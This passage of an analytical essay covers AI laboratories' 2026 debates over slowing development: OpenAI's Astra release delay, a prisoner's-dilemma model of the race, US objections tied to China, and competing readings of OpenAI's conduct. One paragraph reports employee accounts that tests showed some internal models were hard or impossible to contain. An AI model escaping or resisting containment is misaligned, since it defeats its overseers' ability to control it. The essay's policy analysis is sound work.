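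eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that the pause was only partial. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Forlini. At the rate reasoning models have been improving, two weeks of progress adds about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

OpenAI reached its decision on Astra on 7 August and released the model on 3 September, so the delay was at most 27 days. It had said all along that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and it kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The week of the launch, Altman said the next generation would be "sobering for everybody" and that OpenAI was already slowing parts of its development, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported.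 Five days after the launch, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

The delay to the largest planned training run could matter most. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether the run has restarted. If it is still on hold, OpenAI has given up much more than two weeks, and it would be odd for the company not to say so.

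In late November the worry moved from how fast to release models to whether to release them at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that tests had shown that some of these models were hard or impossible to contain. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are unnamed, but there are many of them, and neither company contradicted the main point in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and mentioned the training delay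 listed in the table.

One option under discussion is for companies to keep their best models internal, though Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Competitors could no longer copy the models' answers, but this would not necessarily slow the race, because a company can use a private model to design the next one. OpenAI's researchers already get about three days of work from AI agents for every day they work themselves.

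### Why nobody slows down alone

Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, and a small example shows what that involves. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or keep racing. A company earns 5 if it is level with its rival, 8 if it is ahead and 1 if it is behind. If either of them races, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing while the other slows down is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives A's expected payoff and then B's:

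| | B slows down | B keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 5, 5 | 0.8, 6.4 |
| **A keeps racing** | 6.4, 0.8 | 4, 4 |

If B slows down, A gets 6.4 by racing and 5 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 0.8 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 4, though each would get 5 if both slowed down. Promises alone cannot sustain a deal to slow down, so A and B need someone who can punish whichever of them breaks it.

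If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, racing alone is worth only 4, and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to slow down as long as the other does. The threshold for this change is 37.5 percent in this example, but it is much lower if the companies count a disaster as worse than earning nothing, as people who expect human extinction presumably would. With a disaster valued at −22, the threshold is 10 percent, which is about where Hubinger puts the risk over a decade. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so alarm alone does not end the race. But the companies no longer need punishment to keep to a slowdown, only a reliable way to see that the other has slowed down too.

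The petition's modest request is therefore more sensible than it looks. Tools for checking what other laboratories are training would be enough for frightened companies, and nothing can be enforced on the rest without such tools. Pachocki made the same point in August, when he said it was important to start building tools for pacing "across labs and across countries".

In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to agree among themselves on a pacing framework, without waiting for the federal government. Competition law could be an obstacle because it restricts deals in which rivals hold back products. The companies would also have to check on one another.

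### The American government's answer about China

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the US government's objection to a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, nothing else would matter.

In the table, Bessent assumes that B keeps racing, in which case racing is A's best reply however high the risk. But if Chinese companies depend on distillation as much as American security agencies allege, they would slow down if American companies did, because they would have fewer new models to learn from.

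That does not settle the matter, because a laboratory that slows down can still catch up. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind and would move at half its usual speed without American models to copy. It would draw level after a one-year American pause. A short pause would leave the United States ahead, but a long one would need China's agreement. Some experts want a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify the other's restraint. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes rules for the United States alone.

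Washington has also shown that it can hold AI companies back. Officials kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks and made OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use finished models but didn't stop anyone from training new ones, so they are not the pause that Bessent ruled out. They do make it harder to believe that the government has no way to slow AI companies.

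### Two readings of OpenAI's position

On the favourable reading, OpenAI was doing what it was founded to do. The founders thought a careful laboratory needed to be among the leaders to have any influence, and in 2026 Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading laboratory, told governments that the pace was unsafe. People listen to him because OpenAI builds the models he is worried about. OpenAI also stopped some of its training because a model looked too dangerous, which no company is known to have done before. Altman said at the time that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum".

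This defence of OpenAI is only partly convincing. Anthropic called for a way to pause before OpenAI did, so the warning did not depend on OpenAI being at the frontier in 2026, though Anthropic might not exist without OpenAI. No government or other laboratory is known to have slowed down because OpenAI asked. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that people who want to stay in charge of their civilisation will need "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

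The unfavourable reading is that OpenAI helped to create a race and now cannot leave it. Pachocki comes close to admitting this in his essay, where he describes a collective mistake and then explains why his company has to take part. I find this reading more convincing, mainly because of the order of events. In April, OpenAI withdrew its promise to step aside. It then asked for a coordinated slowdown in June, paused for two weeks in the summer and released Astra in September.

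The prisoner's dilemma partly excuses OpenAI. It is unreasonable to expect a company to stop alone if its competitors will carry on, and a stop-and-assist deal with Anthropic would have left Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories still racing. But the dilemma does not excuse opposing rules that would bind OpenAI's American competitors as well. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed out in September that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Companies often object that a patchwork of state laws is hard to follow, which is a fair complaint about any one bill. Yet Pachocki asked for outside audits that same week, and OpenAI could have supported them without slowing down.
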